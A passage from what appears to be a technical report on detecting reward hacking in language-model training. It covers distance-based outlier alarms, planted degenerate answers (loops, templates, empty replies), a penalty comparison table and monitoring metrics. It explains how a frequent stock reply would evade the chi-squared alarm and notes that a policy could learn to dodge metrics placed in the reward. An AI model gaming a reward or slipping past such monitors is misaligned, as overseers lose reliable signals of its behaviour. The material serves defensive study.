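If a stock reply makes up 1% of the answers, its squared distance can be at most 99, however strange the reply is. Ordinary answers average about 100 when the vector has 100 entries, so the stock reply would look no more unusual than a normal answer. A reply that the supervised model writes once in 10,000 times has a limit of 9,999 and could stand out clearly.

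Miao and colleagues also use the distance as an alarm. If the supervised answers follow a Gaussian, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives each new answer a p-value. They report the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01, which should start at about 1%. During training with an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low and then rose sharply as outliers appeared. For a 100-entry vector, the cutoff is a squared distance of about 136, so the 1% stock reply could never set off the alarm. They discard extreme supervised answers before fitting, but this reply wouldn't count as extreme.

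### Planting bad answers before training

Each detector can miss some kinds of degenerate text, so a designer should test them on such text. He et al. did this for evaluation scores, and the same approach works for a reward. Before training, the designer collects a few hundred prompts with an ordinary answer to each. Each prompt also gets an empty reply, a reply that repeats the ordinary answer's first sentence to full length, and a stock template. The designer then runs the reward model and the reference model on all of them.

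We can use the reference model's likelihoods to calculate how much higher the reward model must score the ordinary answer for it to come out ahead. The table uses the report's earlier illustrative figures, which are −600 nats for an ordinary 200-token answer, −63.6 for the loop, −60 for a 200-token template and −9.1 for an empty reply. The weights are 0.05 for the total log-likelihood and the KL penalty, and 1 for the average log-likelihood. A negative figure means the ordinary answer can score up to that many points lower and still come out ahead.

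| Planted answer | Penalty on the total | Penalty on the average | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 26.8 | 2.7 | −3.2 |
| Template | 27.0 | 2.7 | −3.0 |
| Empty reply | 29.5 | −6.1 | −0.5 |

The KL column assumes that the base model nearly always writes ordinary answers. No reward model is likely to give a lead of 27 points, so a penalty on the total with this weight would fail the check. A lead of 2.7 points is possible but requires the reward model to be about 94% sure. Under the KL penalty, the empty reply wins if the reward model overrates it by more than half a point. At the weight of 0.001 used in some recent runs, that margin shrinks to 0.01 points.

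The designer can then compare these requirements with the reward model's scores. The prompts with the smallest leads matter more than the average, because the policy can write a different answer to each prompt. The planted text should also vary in strength. BARTScore for summaries penalised 10 copies and rewarded 20, so a test with only 10 copies would have missed the problem. If the setup includes a detector, the designer can set its threshold to flag 1% of the ordinary answers and count how many of each planted kind it catches.

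Planted answers cover only the failures that somebody thought of. The extra solved problem that a policy learned to append in one of the confidence experiments would have been hard to guess beforehand. During training, it therefore helps to track a few measurements on the policy's own answers:

- The share of repeated four-token phrases within an answer, and the share of answers that open with the same words as answers to other prompts. The first detects loops and the second detects templates.
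- The whole distribution of lengths, including the share of answers under about five tokens and the share that reach the limit.
- The upper tail of average log-likelihood under the frozen reference model. Before training, find the level that only 1% of ordinary answers of similar length exceed, then track the share of new answers above it.

The high-likelihood tail is more sensitive than the average. Suppose ordinary answers average −1.5 nats per token and 5% of answers turn into loops at −0.3. The average moves only to −1.44, while the share of answers above the tail's threshold rises from 1% to about 6%. An empty reply has a low average log-likelihood and would not appear in this tail, so detecting it requires the length measurement.

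These measurements should go only to a human reviewer and not into the reward, because the policy could learn to evade them there. The reviewer can also use them to choose which answers to read. If 5% of answers are loops, a random sample of ten contains none about 60% of the time, whereas about five in six of the answers above the threshold would be loops.
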